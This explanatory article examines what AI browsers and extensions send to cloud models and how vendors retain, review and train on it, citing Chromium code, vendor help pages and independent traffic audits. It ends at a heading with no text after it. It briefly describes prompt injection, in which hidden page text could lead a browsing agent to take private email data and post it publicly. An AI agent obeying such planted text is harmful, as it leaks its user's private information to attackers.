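# Privacy consequences of sending full browsing context to cloud AI models

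## What is an AI browser, and what is browsing context?

An AI browser is a web browser, or a browser with an extension, in which an AI model can read pages and answer questions about them. Some of these models, called agents, can also click, type and open pages to finish a task. In most products, the model runs on a company's servers rather than the user's own machine, so the browser sends material from the page to those servers and receives the answer back. This is called cloud inference. Most of the privacy questions about AI browsers start from it, because the company has to receive the page, or a good part of it, for its model to answer a question about it.

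### What an ordinary browser already sends

An ordinary browser already shares data about its user. To fetch a page, it sends the website the page's address, the device's network address, some details of the software and its language, and any cookies (small files) that the site saved on an earlier visit. Most commercial pages also contain code from advertising and analytics firms that makes the browser contact those firms too, which is how one advertising company can follow a person across unrelated sites.

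The browser's maker receives less data. It gets crash reports and usage statistics (telemetry), requests for updates, the letters a user types into the address bar if search suggestions are on, and web addresses to check against lists of dangerous sites, often in a shortened and scrambled form. If a user turns on synchronisation, the maker's servers also store their history, bookmarks and passwords. Only some browsers encrypt this synchronised data so that the maker cannot read it.

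The browser's maker does not normally receive the contents of the pages a user visits. When a customer opens a bank account page, the bank sends it encrypted, and the browser decrypts and displays it on the customer's device, so the browser's maker does not learn the balance. The bank also does not know that a clinic's booking page is open in the next tab.

### What changes when a model reads the page

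An AI browser copies a page's content after decrypting it. On a bank's website, the padlock in the address bar still means that the connection between the bank and the device is encrypted, but the browser then sends the copy to a different company for the model to process.

Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* describes how Smart Window, an optional Firefox mode with a built-in assistant, handles a request. A small model on the device first decides whether the user's words are a chat or a web search. For a chat, the assistant combines the question with any browsing material that seems relevant and sends this prompt to a Mozilla server, which forwards it to a large language model run by another company. If the question is about a recipe from yesterday, the assistant may search the titles and addresses in the user's browsing history, reopen the likely pages in the background and add the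 pages' text to the prompt, which both companies then handle. The model's operator sees Mozilla's network address instead of the user's, but this protects the user less if a page in the prompt includes their name.

The model's view of a page can also differ from the user's, and it varies with how each product packages the page. A browser holds every page as a tree of headings, paragraphs, buttons and form fields, called the Document Object Model (DOM). The tree includes unopened menus, text the user hasn't scrolled to, and hidden fields. A model that works from the DOM may receive all of this. One that works from a screenshot gets only what is on the screen, including anything unrelated that was visible at the time.

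Attackers can also use invisible text for prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in a page or message for instructions from its user. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* (as of August 2026) warns that prompt injection could make an agent take private information from a person's emails and post it on a public website.

### Browsing context

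Browsing context is everything about a person's browsing that a product's model can receive, though no product takes in all of it for every question.

| Part | Example | Who usually has it when no AI model is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Page content | A recipe and the comments under it | The website |
| Addresses | A search address containing the words "bankruptcy lawyer" | The search engine, and the history list on the device |
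| Open tabs | A clinic's booking page behind a work document | Each site knows only about its own tab |
| History | A year of visited pages | The device, and the browser's maker if synchronisation is on |
| Form entries | A half-filled visa application | The device, and sometimes the website, whose code can record typing before the user presses "send" |
| Screenshots | A picture of an inbox, with a dozen subject lines | Nobody, as a rule |
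| Account pages | A bank balance | The bank |

Someone already holds most of this information, but people were protected mainly because it was scattered across different places. An assistant is useful because it brings the pieces together. In November 2026, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* that Gemini in Chrome can draw on up to ten open tabs for its answers. Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026), an announcement of 13 May, describes broader access. With the user's permission, the Copilot assistant reads across every open tab and also draws on browsing history and past chats. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (OpenAI, 2025), the launch post for a browser the company has since closed, gives the example of a request to find all the job postings a person had looked at last week and summarise the trends in them.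 The request is reasonable, but it requires a record of the week's browsing, and the answer can reveal that the person plans to leave their job.

Some products also store a summary of past browsing, called a browser memory, which the model uses to personalise later answers. In Mozilla's example, a user searches for vegan restaurants, chats about vegan recipes and asks whether Oreos are vegan, and the assistant may infer that the user is interested in veganism. The user never stated that interest, so the memory is new personal data created by the software.

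### Assistants, agents and session cookies

An assistant answers questions without changing the page, while an agent can take actions on it. Vendors often sell the two abilities separately. For example, when Google opened Gemini in Chrome to all Android users in the United States, it offered summaries and answers to everyone but limited auto browse, which can book a parking space, to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers (Dsilva, 2026, *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*).

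Agents tend to read more because they work in a cycle of looking at the page, choosing a step, taking it and looking at the result. Microsoft says Copilot takes screenshots of the pages it visits for this purpose, so a task that involves five websites produces screenshots from all five. Google tells users that Gemini chooses which sites to use for a task and may share personal information with them. An agent can therefore send information to websites the user may not have chosen, as well as to the vendor.

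Session cookies give an agent much of its access. After checking a user's password, a website sends the browser a session cookie, which the browser includes with every later request to show that the user is signed in. Anyone who has the cookie can often act as that user without knowing the password. The model doesn't need to see the cookie; it only has to work in a browser that has one. Microsoft says that Copilot in Edge is signed in to any site it can reach where the user is already signed in. To avoid this, the company suggests deleting all cookies first or starting with a new browser profile. It adds that Copilot cannot reach saved passwords, autofill data or wallet information while it browses, but this protects users less than it might seem to, because Copilot doesn't need a password on a site where the user is already signed in.

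It therefore matters which browser the agent uses, and OpenAI offers three options. Its Chrome extension works in the user's existing profile, with the cookies, open tabs and signed-in sessions already there. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app also runs on the user's computer but keeps its own separate state, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The third, a cloud browser, runs on OpenAI's computers and holds its own cookies and sessions. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page current in November 2026, it uses none of the tabs, history, saved passwords or sign-ins in the user's personal browser, and the model cannot see a password entered through the secure sign-in form.

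That limits what the agent can reach, but a person who signs in to a utility account there opens a session on OpenAI's machine. The session stays available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

In descriptions of AI browsers, "local" can refer to where actions run rather than where the model runs. Microsoft says that all of Copilot's actions run locally in the browser. This means that the clicking happens there, not that the model runs on the device, and Microsoft mentions on the same support page that Copilot sends screenshots. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar split in its built-in browser. The browser is in the desktop app, but the session that directs it runs in the cloud.

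### The products in December 2026

Most of the large browser makers and AI companies now sell something of this kind, and the names change every few months.

- Gemini in Chrome is Google's assistant in the browser's side panel. Its agent, auto browse, arrived on 28 January 2026, as reported in Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).
- Gemini Spark is a background agent that Google launched on 19 May 2026. On 30 July Coimbra and Dsilva (2026), in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*, announced that it could use Chrome and the user's logged-in accounts, with permission. If the user's computer goes to sleep in the middle of a task, Spark may carry on in a remote browser, so Google notes that browsing data can end up in two places. PPC Land's *Gemini Spark blocks EU and UK users as Google adds 160 countries* reported in July that the Chrome feature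 was not available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria.
- ChatGPT has the desktop browser, the cloud browser and the Chrome extension. For the extension, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives reading an internal dashboard and filling out a form as typical jobs.
- Claude in Chrome is an extension for paying customers that reads, clicks and types on pages where the user is signed in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, as of November 2026, tells users to avoid banking and health records. New users now get Claude's built-in browser by default, while existing ones stay in their own Chrome.
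- Comet is a whole browser from the search company Perplexity, first released in July 2025. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists a free tier and a $20 tier with access to the agent.
- Copilot in Edge absorbed the earlier Copilot Mode, which Microsoft retired on 13 May 2026. At that date the agent, Browse with Copilot, was open only to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States.
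- Firefox Smart Window is opt-in and needs a Mozilla account. Users can pick the model, or point the browser at one of their own, in which case Mozilla says the data does not pass through its servers.
- Brave Leo is the assistant in the Brave browser. It summarises pages and answers questions about them.

Personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, overlap with all of these but are not browsers. They carry out errands on the web for a user, through accounts the user has connected. They use the same websites and accounts that the user would reach through a browser, but the user may have no browser window open.

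### The rise and closure of Atlas

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas for macOS on 21 October 2025. It had a sidebar that answered questions about the current page, optional browser memories, and an agent mode in preview for some paying customers. When people first opened the browser, OpenAI invited them to import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history from their old one. A switch in the address bar let them hide a particular site from ChatGPT.

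OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it was closing Atlas, which stopped working on 9 August after less than ten months. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, saw this as a reorganization rather than a retreat, since the new ChatGPT desktop app took over the browsing functions and added a cloud browser. By the end of July, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* described a side chat, much like the Atlas sidebar, in the desktop app and the Chrome extension. It answers questions about the open page and can refer to recently visited pages if the user has enabled browser history.

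OpenAI's shutdown instructions for Atlas, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, gave users about thirty days to export what they wanted to keep and asked workplace administrators to remind people that cookie and session files are sensitive. Bookmarks would not transfer automatically. ChatGPT conversations did not need to be moved because OpenAI stores them separately from the browser's data. Someone who had asked Atlas about a medical page could therefore lose the browser and its history but still have the conversation about that page in their ChatGPT account.

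### What can happen to the data afterwards

Suppose a patient opens a letter on a hospital's website and asks an assistant to explain it. The text of the letter is now on a company's server, which raises several different privacy concerns. Retention is how long the company keeps the text. Training is using the text to adjust future models. A legal demand is an order or request from a court, the police or an opposing lawyer to hand it over. A leak exposes it to outsiders through a break-in, a careless setting or an agent tricked by a malicious page. Inference, unlike in "cloud inference", means working out something the letter doesn't state, such as a diagnosis from the name of the clinic and the spacing of the appointments.

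A promise not to train on browsing data doesn't limit how long a company keeps the data or what it infers from it. Microsoft says it never uses Copilot's browsing screenshots for training, but that it keeps them for up to 30 days unless the user deletes the conversation sooner. During that time, a thief or a court could still obtain them. Short retention protects users more, because a company cannot lose or surrender data it has already deleted, but it doesn't prevent inference. To build its Memories, Mozilla by default processes browsing activity on its server and keeps none of it there afterwards, but the resulting inferences, such as that the user is probably vegan, remain on the user's device.

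## What leaves the device, and when?

When a patient asks an assistant to explain a letter on a hospital's website, the browser first copies the page into a form the model can read and removes some parts, such as passwords. It may then add other tabs, earlier messages or stored memories before sending the combined material to the vendor's servers. The user sees only the question and the answer. Outsiders know about these steps from source code, help pages and a few researchers who have intercepted the traffic.

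Some agents combine the DOM with screenshots (*FP-Agent*, 2026). Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, instead favours combining some screenshots with the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that browsers keep for screen readers. In one of Vardanyan's examples, a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines of the page's code but only two lines in the accessibility tree. The shorter version takes less computation to process, but it isn't much more private, because it drops layout code and keeps the names and labels the model needs.

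### Chrome's structured copy

Chrome's method is unusually easy to check because much of the code is public. Chromium's *Annotated Page Content (APC)*, a guide from the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, describes the format as of December 2025. Chrome uses the layout tree, which holds only what the browser renders, rather than the DOM, so a menu that the page hasn't opened is usually left out. Text further down the page is included because the format is meant to cover whatever a user could find by scrolling or searching.

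Chrome records each element's text, styling and position. It also records a link's destination address and a form field's name, type and current value. The copy can therefore include a half-written complaint in a text box before the user submits it. Chrome leaves out scripts. For a PDF, it sends the raw file.

The format can also include information about what the user is doing. Chromium's conversion code has fields for selected text, the mouse position and the active element on the page, and another Chromium file has a field for a screenshot of the tab. These fields show what Chrome can package, but Chrome may not fill every one for every question.

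Passwords get the most protection. According to the guide, Chrome omits the contents of a password field unless the user has made them visible. The code looks stricter, because it redacts any field marked as having been a password field. That should cover a password revealed with a "show password" button, which usually turns the field into an ordinary text box.

Payment cards had less protection. In December 2025 the code could use Chrome's autofill system to recognise card fields, but the switch for removing their contents was off by default. Google can change such switches remotely, so any particular copy of Chrome may have behaved differently. The code also leaves content in when it doesn't recognise the redaction category. A developer wrote in a comment that "we default to not redacting and just best-effort log".

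Screenshots need their own filter, because deleting a card number from the text doesn't remove it from the image. Lin (2026), in *[APC] Redact sensitive payment fields from screenshots using APC*, proposed a change to Chromium that would use the recorded position of each card field to cover it up. Reviewers were still discussing the change on 5 February 2026. One reviewer pointed out that the redaction would silently fail if the position were missing.

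Dejan's *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat*, an analysis by a search-marketing agency, examined what Gemini receives from Chrome. Dejan shared the agency's homepage with Gemini and asked the model to show what it had received. Chrome had extracted 471 elements, mostly layout containers among those it left out, and 198 reached Gemini as text, each with a numbered label so that the model could refer to it or click it. A model's description of its own input is weak evidence because models can make things up, but the labels matched the format in Chromium's code. Another test gave stronger evidence, as Gemini reported the correct account balance when an online banking page was open.

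The balance passed through Chrome's filters because they check for certain kinds of form field. They don't check whether the text on a page is sensitive, so the code extracts a balance like any other text.

The sources disagree about how Chrome handles embedded frames, which show one site's content inside another site's page, as when a shop's checkout page includes a card processor's form. According to the guide, Chrome labels each frame with the site it came from, and the software that receives the data has to handle it properly. Dejan reports that Chrome removes the contents of frames from other sites and leaves only the site's name. If Dejan is right, the card form would be missing from the text but could still appear in a screenshot.

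### Claude's screenshots

Claude in Chrome relies heavily on screenshots. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, it captures the tabs it is working in, and whatever is visible in them becomes part of the conversation.

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists a permission that lets the extension read the text of web pages and another that lets it click, type and take screenshots. Claude can also read the browser's console, a developer tool that records errors and network requests. If a user drags several tabs into Claude's tab group, Claude can view all of them at once.

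Unlike Chrome, which filters by field, Anthropic mostly filters by site. Claude cannot open adult sites or known piracy sites, and it asks permission before opening financial sites. Employers can restrict it to a list of approved sites. Once Claude is allowed on a page, though, the screenshot shows what the user would see. Dots normally hide passwords, but an address or a diagnosis is visible. Anthropic therefore tells users not to open the extension while sensitive information is on the screen.

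When Claude works without asking for approval at each step, an automated check examines its actions for signs of risk or hidden instructions (prompt injection). The check can access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep an additional copy of that screenshot in its record of the check.

### When the user asks

A request from the user is the most familiar trigger, but the user may share a page before typing anything. Anthropic says Claude takes screenshots of the active tab when someone opens the side panel. Google's *Meet Gemini in Chrome* says the assistant activates only when the user clicks its icon or presses a shortcut, but *Use Gemini in Chrome* adds that opening the assistant shares the current tab by default. Google doesn't make clear whether the page's text leaves the device at that moment or with the first question. Users can remove the tab from the conversation or turn off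 default sharing in Chrome's settings.

One question can also draw on more than the open page. A user can add other tabs, and Chrome marks each tab in use with a glowing underline. Gemini receives the device's precise location if the user has granted permission; otherwise, Google estimates the location from the network address. When the shared tab is a Google Doc, Gemini may fetch the whole document directly from the user's Workspace account, including parts the tab hasn't loaded. Google already stores that text, so it doesn't leave the device, but the user's question gives a model access to it.

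Google has also been testing automatic tab sharing in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. Windows Report's *Chrome lets Google AI Mode automatically access open tabs* described a setting in Canary, Chrome's experimental edition, that shares the open tabs Chrome selects as relevant in every conversation, though users can list sites that it must never share. Venkat's *Chrome Now Warns Users When AI Mode Shares Tab Content With Google* described a notice in Canary that Chrome sends the contents and addresses of shared tabs to Google. Automatic sharing would make consent much broader, since a user who asks about a holiday would have to remember what else was open.

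### When an agent works through a task

An agent captures the page again after each step, so a single instruction can trigger dozens of captures. Claude in Chrome also lets users schedule daily or weekly tasks, so captures may continue long after the user last thought about the task.

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it has to resend a record of the task so far each time, and the amount of data sent adds up quickly. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) calls this record the interaction history. It holds the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses, and it can keep data from one website available after the agent has moved to another.

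Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each step produces a page snapshot of 10,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. That is roughly 7,500 English words per page. The distinct content comes to

20 × 10,000 = 200,000 tokens.

If the software resends the full history, the model receives one snapshot at the first step, two at the second and twenty at the last. The total is

10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 10,000 × 210 = 2,100,000 tokens.

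The instructions and the agent's replies would add a little more. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a 40-step task would send 8.2 million tokens, nearly four times as many.

Developers have good reasons to cut this down, since long histories are slow and expensive and can make the model lose track of what matters. Vardanyan recommends compressing old steps into a lightweight history. There are two ways to save, and they affect privacy differently:

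| What the software keeps over 20 steps | Distinct page content | Total given to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Every snapshot in full | 200,000 tokens | 2,100,000 tokens |
| The latest three snapshots | 200,000 tokens | 570,000 tokens |
| Only the current snapshot | 200,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Every snapshot, each cut to 2,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens | 420,000 tokens |
| Only the current snapshot, cut to 2,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens |

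Dropping old snapshots reduces repetition, but the vendor has still received every page once. Only smaller snapshots reduce how much the vendor receives, and the privacy benefit depends on what the software cuts. If it removes menus and layout code, the snapshot may shrink by four-fifths and still contain an entire medical letter. Likewise, a summary of an old step can still include an account balance after the page itself is dropped.

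For privacy, the 200,000 tokens matter more than the 2.1 million, since sending a page twenty times doesn't reveal twenty times as much. But the repetition keeps an early page in the model's context when the agent reaches an unrelated website, and may put the same page in the records of many requests. If the vendor's servers store the conversation, the device can upload each snapshot just once, and the servers can include it in later requests to the model.

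### When nobody has asked

Some data can leave the device even when the user hasn't asked the assistant a question or given it a task. Kaul tested this in Perplexity's browser, Comet, in *Perplexity Comet leaks your entire browsing history to their servers*. Kaul turned off every toggle in Comet's privacy and security settings, including the ones for search suggestions, and cleared the browsing data. Kaul then used a program called Proxyman to record the browser's encrypted traffic, opened a new tab, typed the address of a personal website and pressed Enter. Comet sent a request to Perplexity's suggestion service whose "source_tab_url" field contained the site's address. Turning off the assistant as well made no difference.

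Kaul first found this in version 141 of Comet and reproduced it in version 149 on 27 June 2026. Perplexity does not appear to have replied publicly.

Kaul works for a competitor. *Agentic Browser Security*, a post by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib on Brave's website about a different flaw in Comet, lists Kaul as Brave's vice president for privacy and security. That is a reason to want someone independent to repeat the test, but Kaul published the steps and the name of the field, so anyone with the same tools can try it.

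The test shows that the address left the device even though the settings suggested it wouldn't. It doesn't show whether Perplexity stored the address or linked it to an account. Kaul's title refers to the "entire browsing history", but the published example covers only one site. Comet may send the address for an innocent reason, such as making suggestions more relevant to the current page. But addresses can be revealing by themselves, and Kaul found no setting that stopped Comet from sending them.

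### An audit of ten extensions

The broadest independent measurement so far, *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025), examined the ten most popular Chrome extensions that combined AI search answers, chat about a page and page summaries. The extensions were Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, Harpa, Wiseone, TinaMind and Copilot: AI Assistant, which is a separate product from Copilot in Edge. Installations ranged from 30,000 for Copilot: AI Assistant to 4 million for Sider.

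To see what the extensions sent, the researchers used Mitmproxy, a program that decrypts traffic between a browser and the internet. They visited 20 websites with each extension, for a total of 200 experiments. Half of the sites were public, such as CNN and Wikipedia. The other half were private sites where the researchers signed in with their own accounts, including a university health portal, Gmail, Facebook, Chase and the US tax authority. On each site, they asked the extension to summarise the page and then answer a follow-up question about its content.

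None of the ten extensions used a model running on the laptop. Nine sent requests to their own servers first, while ChatGPT for Google sent them directly from the browser to ChatGPT. The researchers saw no sign that any extension monitored ordinary scrolling and clicking in the background, but Sider and Copilot responded automatically when a user searched on Google.

Once in use, many of the extensions collected whatever was on the page. Harpa collected the full DOM on all 20 sites, including health records, student records and private messages, although its Chrome Web Store page said it did not collect user data. Several extensions answered detailed questions about a patient's medical history using data from the health portal. Only Merlin also recorded what users typed into forms, including a social security number on the tax authority's refund page.

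Two extensions worked without automatically sending page contents. Perplexity's sent the page's address, and the company's server fetched the page. Since the server wasn't signed in to the user's accounts, it couldn't retrieve private pages, although it still received their addresses. Wiseone asked for consent on each new website. Some other apparent limits on collection were accidental. The extensions often gave incomplete answers about Netflix, Tinder and Chase, but the researchers traced this to the capture software, which failed to read parts of those pages.

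Data also reached companies that had no part in answering the question. Merlin sent the user's raw query to Google Analytics, a service that measures how people use websites and apps. Both Merlin and Sider sent it identifiers for users and their chats, and TinaMind sent similar identifiers to another Google address. Harpa and MaxAI shared the addresses of visited pages with Mixpanel, an analytics firm. Harpa and Copilot stored the whole chat history in the browser and sent it to their own servers with each new query.

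The researchers then tested whether the extensions built profiles of their users. They invented a rich man from southern California, born in 1989, who loved horses, and revealed these five traits in different ways. In the search test, they typed revealing statements into Google and repeated them to the assistant if it hadn't responded. In the browsing test, they only visited pages. Vekaria explained in UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?* that, to suggest wealth, they looked at vintage cars worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and later asked, "Am I rich?" A third test added a summary of each page. They repeated every test three times, took the majority answer, and asked again in a new tab to see whether the profile carried over.

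After the search test, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider recognised all five traits and used the profile in a new tab. Harpa also recognised all five but lost them in the new tab, while Perplexity and TinaMind showed no clear signs of profiling. The researchers suspect that Monica and Sider store the profile on company servers, because in a simpler test both had seemed to forget an earlier statement when the user moved to another page.

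The search test mostly shows that an assistant can remember what a user has told it. The browsing test more directly addresses whether an assistant learns from the pages a person reads, but its evidence is thin. After browsing, Sider and Monica identified the user's age group and love of horses, but they gave the same answers in the control test, when nobody had revealed anything. On individual questions, only Merlin (interest in horses) and MaxAI (interest in horses and age) did better after browsing than in the control test.

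The peer-reviewed version by Vekaria and colleagues, presented at USENIX Security in August 2025, covers nine assistants instead of ten and has the same main conclusions. Both versions predate most of today's built-in assistants, and the extensions may have changed since. The findings are good evidence of what an extension with access to a page can do, but they don't show what Gemini in Chrome or Copilot in Edge sends in December 2026. Dejan and Kaul tested newer products, but each looked at only one browser and a handful of pages. No one seems to have audited the built-in assistants on the same scale yet.

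### When the browser itself is in the cloud

With a local browser, a copy of the page leaves the device, but the session cookie can stay on it. With a cloud browser, the encrypted connection from the website ends at the vendor's computer, so the vendor receives the whole page, including the parts the model never reads. The page may never reach the user's device. With ChatGPT's cloud browser, a task can continue after the user closes the laptop.

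Signing in takes more care because the user has to send a password to a browser on someone else's computer. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT pauses at a sign-in page and shows a secure form. Before the form appears, a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the website's address. The password and any security code then go directly to the remote browser, and ChatGPT doesn't store the password. These protections are worthwhile, but the password still passes through a computer that OpenAI controls, and the user has to trust the company's description of what happens there. The form protects only what users type into it, and OpenAI warns them never to paste a password into the conversation.

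Anthropic offers something similar for a browser on the user's own computer. With 1Password for Claude, the password manager fills in the login after the user approves it, so neither the password nor the one-time code enters the conversation.

In both cases the agent works in a signed-in account. The cloud browser keeps that session on OpenAI's servers, but it can reach only the accounts the user has signed in to there. By default ChatGPT asks before visiting a new website, but users can let it approve sites automatically or allow all of them, which OpenAI advises against.

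Users can delete cookies for one site or all sites in ChatGPT's settings. This signs the cloud browser out of those sites but doesn't remove what ChatGPT has already read. Information from the pages it used for a task falls under the user's general ChatGPT data settings, so a saved conversation can still contain details of a utility bill after the user has signed out of the utility company's site.

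## How long do vendors keep the data, who reads it and does it train models?

Vendors often delete a page sooner than the conversation about it. They may delete the page soon after the model reads it but keep the question and answer in the user's account for months or years. The answer often repeats the important part of the page, so that information remains after the page is deleted.

According to Microsoft's *How Context Clues work in Copilot in Edge*, Edge can share page content, screenshots, addresses and browsing history with Copilot, but only the user's prompt and Copilot's response enter the conversation history. Microsoft keeps that history for 18 months by default. If a patient asks why a hospital bill is so high, the response may name the hospital, the treatment and the amount, and Microsoft keeps those details as long as it keeps the chat. Microsoft may still store data that stays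 out of the history. It doesn't say in the article whether page data enters any other log, and it keeps screenshots from Copilot's agent for up to 30 days.

Google is less specific about how long it keeps page content. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, dated 29 June 2026 with explanations updated on 10 August, states that Gemini in Chrome logs page content to the user's account "temporarily". Google gives no period, so this could mean an hour or several months. The logged content doesn't appear in Gemini Apps Activity, the list where users can see and delete their chats. Yet the same passage says the activity list includes "info from websites you visit". Perhaps the list holds addresses and extracts while the full text stays in the temporary log, but Google doesn't explain the difference.

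OpenAI and Anthropic set no expiry date for ordinary personal chats. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the user can delete a chat at any time, and the company then has up to 30 days to remove it from its systems. Perplexity trains models on individual users' data unless they opt out. Mozilla doesn't train models on Smart Window data.

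The table covers personal accounts. Most vendors other than Google don't put a fixed revision date on their help pages, so their rows give the latest wording found by December 2026.

| Vendor and date of terms | What it stores | Default retention | Human review | Training by default | What the main switch changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 29 June and 10 August 2026 | Chats and information from websites; page content in a separate log | 18 months for chats; "temporarily" for page content | Yes, for quality and safety | Yes | Keep Activity off: 72 hours and no training, but safety review continues |
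| OpenAI, undated | Chats and saved files | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes, for four listed purposes | Yes | Training off: new chats don't train models, but the history stays |
| Anthropic, undated | Chats, including browser screenshots | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Not covered in the retention article | Only if the user allows it | Training off: old and new chats stay out of future training |
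| Perplexity, undated | Searches, usage data and account details | While the account is active | Not covered in the help article | Yes | Training off: only later data is exempt |
| Microsoft, undated | Prompts, responses and uploaded files | 18 months | Yes, with no opt-out | Yes, with exceptions by country, age and account | Training off: future chats don't train models, but other uses continue |
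| Mozilla, undated | Memories on the device; chat logs only with permission | An unstated "limited period" for memories | Only of chats the user shares | No | Memories off: the browser creates no new ones |

Perplexity's row is the least certain. *How long does Perplexity retain my search history*, an older support article by Gomez, states that the company keeps personal information while an account is active and removes it within 30 days of the account's deletion. In its Slack app directory listing, Perplexity declares that it stores data indefinitely. The two statements are compatible, but neither deals specifically with pages read in Comet. Asking the assistant a question can send the open tab and relevant browsing history to Perplexity's servers, according to the news report *Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser*.

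Mozilla's row is also incomplete because the privacy notice doesn't state how long the outside company that runs the model may keep each prompt.

### What the privacy switches change

Google's Keep Activity setting controls both storage and training. With the setting off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours, uses the last 24 hours of a chat as context for its answers, and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. But the user loses the connection to Google Workspace, so Gemini can't look things up in their email or documents. Gemini Spark, the background agent, only works with Keep Activity on, so its users have to let Google use their activity for training. Turning off the setting later doesn't clear the cookies in Spark's remote browser, which the user has to delete separately.

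According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, turning off "Improve the model for everyone" keeps new chats out of training but doesn't delete the chat history. Some users may think it does. They could also misunderstand Perplexity's "AI data retention" switch, which controls training. Perplexity may still process the data to run and improve the service.

Vendors also differ on whether opting out of training covers older chats. When a user turns off training, Anthropic excludes both previous and new chats from future training. OpenAI promises this only for new conversations, and Perplexity tells users that it can't remove training data it has already collected. In a January post, Microsoft (2025) promised to exclude "past, present, and future conversations", but its current FAQ mentions only future ones. Microsoft may have changed its practice or just its wording. Either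 way, people who opt out now have a weaker written promise than those who opted out in early 2025.

Opting out doesn't remove data from a model that has already been trained. Anthropic says this and adds that training runs already in progress will also keep the data. Training on the data doesn't necessarily mean a model can repeat it later.

Even if a user turns off model training, Microsoft may still use their Copilot conversations for product improvement, advertising, security and compliance. It can use their Copilot history to choose ads if they allow personalised advertising and leave Copilot's personalisation on. Google states that it doesn't use Gemini chats for ads and would tell users if that changed. OpenAI doesn't share conversations with advertisers.

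Microsoft is unclear about whether it trains on European users' data. In *Copilot in Edge*, it writes that it isn't training on consumer data from the UK or the European Economic Area "at this time". But its FAQ lists only Brazil, China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam as countries where it doesn't train on user data. The exemption for Europe may have ended, or the list may be incomplete, so European users would do well to check their training setting.

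### Who reads the conversations

Google sends some Gemini chats to reviewers, including contractors. They judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and write better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google doesn't say how many chats they read.

Before sending a chat to a contractor, Google disconnects it from the user's account. This hides the account name from the reviewer, but not personal details in the chat itself, such as the name and address on a hospital bill. Because the copy is disconnected, the user can no longer delete it. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user clears all their Gemini activity the same day.

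Google warns people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. This advice is harder to follow in a browser than in a chat window, where the user types every word, because opening a browser assistant can share a whole page, including parts the user hasn't read.

OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support and fix faults, handle legal matters, and improve models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these purposes. OpenAI logs all such access and restricts it to people who need it.

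Microsoft doesn't let users opt out of human review, so that it can investigate suspected violations of its rules. It also works with outside research organisations, which can examine Copilot logs to study topics such as how people search for extremist content. Mozilla reads chat logs only if a user chooses to share them as feedback.

### Memories made from browsing

OpenAI's closed Atlas browser shows how a vendor can delete a page quickly and still keep what it learned. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, if a user turned on browser memories, the company's servers summarised the pages they visited. OpenAI applied filters meant to leave out identity numbers, bank details, addresses and medical records, and it did not summarise some sensitive sites. It deleted the page contents right after summarising them and the summaries within seven days.

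OpenAI used the summaries to update longer-lasting memories, which weren't subject to the seven-day limit. One of OpenAI's examples was a memory that a user "regularly browses" two named tea websites. The user could archive a memory or delete the browsing history behind it, but deleting all chats left the memories in place.

Atlas also had two training settings that were easy to confuse. "Include web browsing", which was off by default, controlled whether OpenAI could train on pages the user browsed. The main ChatGPT training setting covered pages attached to a question in the sidebar, as well as browser memories that ChatGPT used in a conversation. If the main setting was on and a patient asked the sidebar about a hospital bill, OpenAI could train on the bill even if "Include web browsing" was off.

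Edge has a similar feature that keeps data for less time. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Journeys*, it groups browsing into unfinished tasks, such as planning a trip, and suggests a next step. The feature is off until a user turns it on. Microsoft's servers then summarise pages, and the feature also uses web addresses, searches, Copilot chats and the time spent on each site. Microsoft deletes older Journeys and the data behind them after 14 days and doesn't use the data for training or advertising. Microsoft also tries to filter out banking and healthcare sites, so a Journey shouldn't contain the hospital bill if the filter recognises the site.

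Mozilla lets its on-device memories expire unless later activity shows they are still relevant. A memory of interest in a single holiday should therefore expire, but memories of a long illness might persist because the patient would keep visiting related pages.

### Chats, the cloud browser and Computer History

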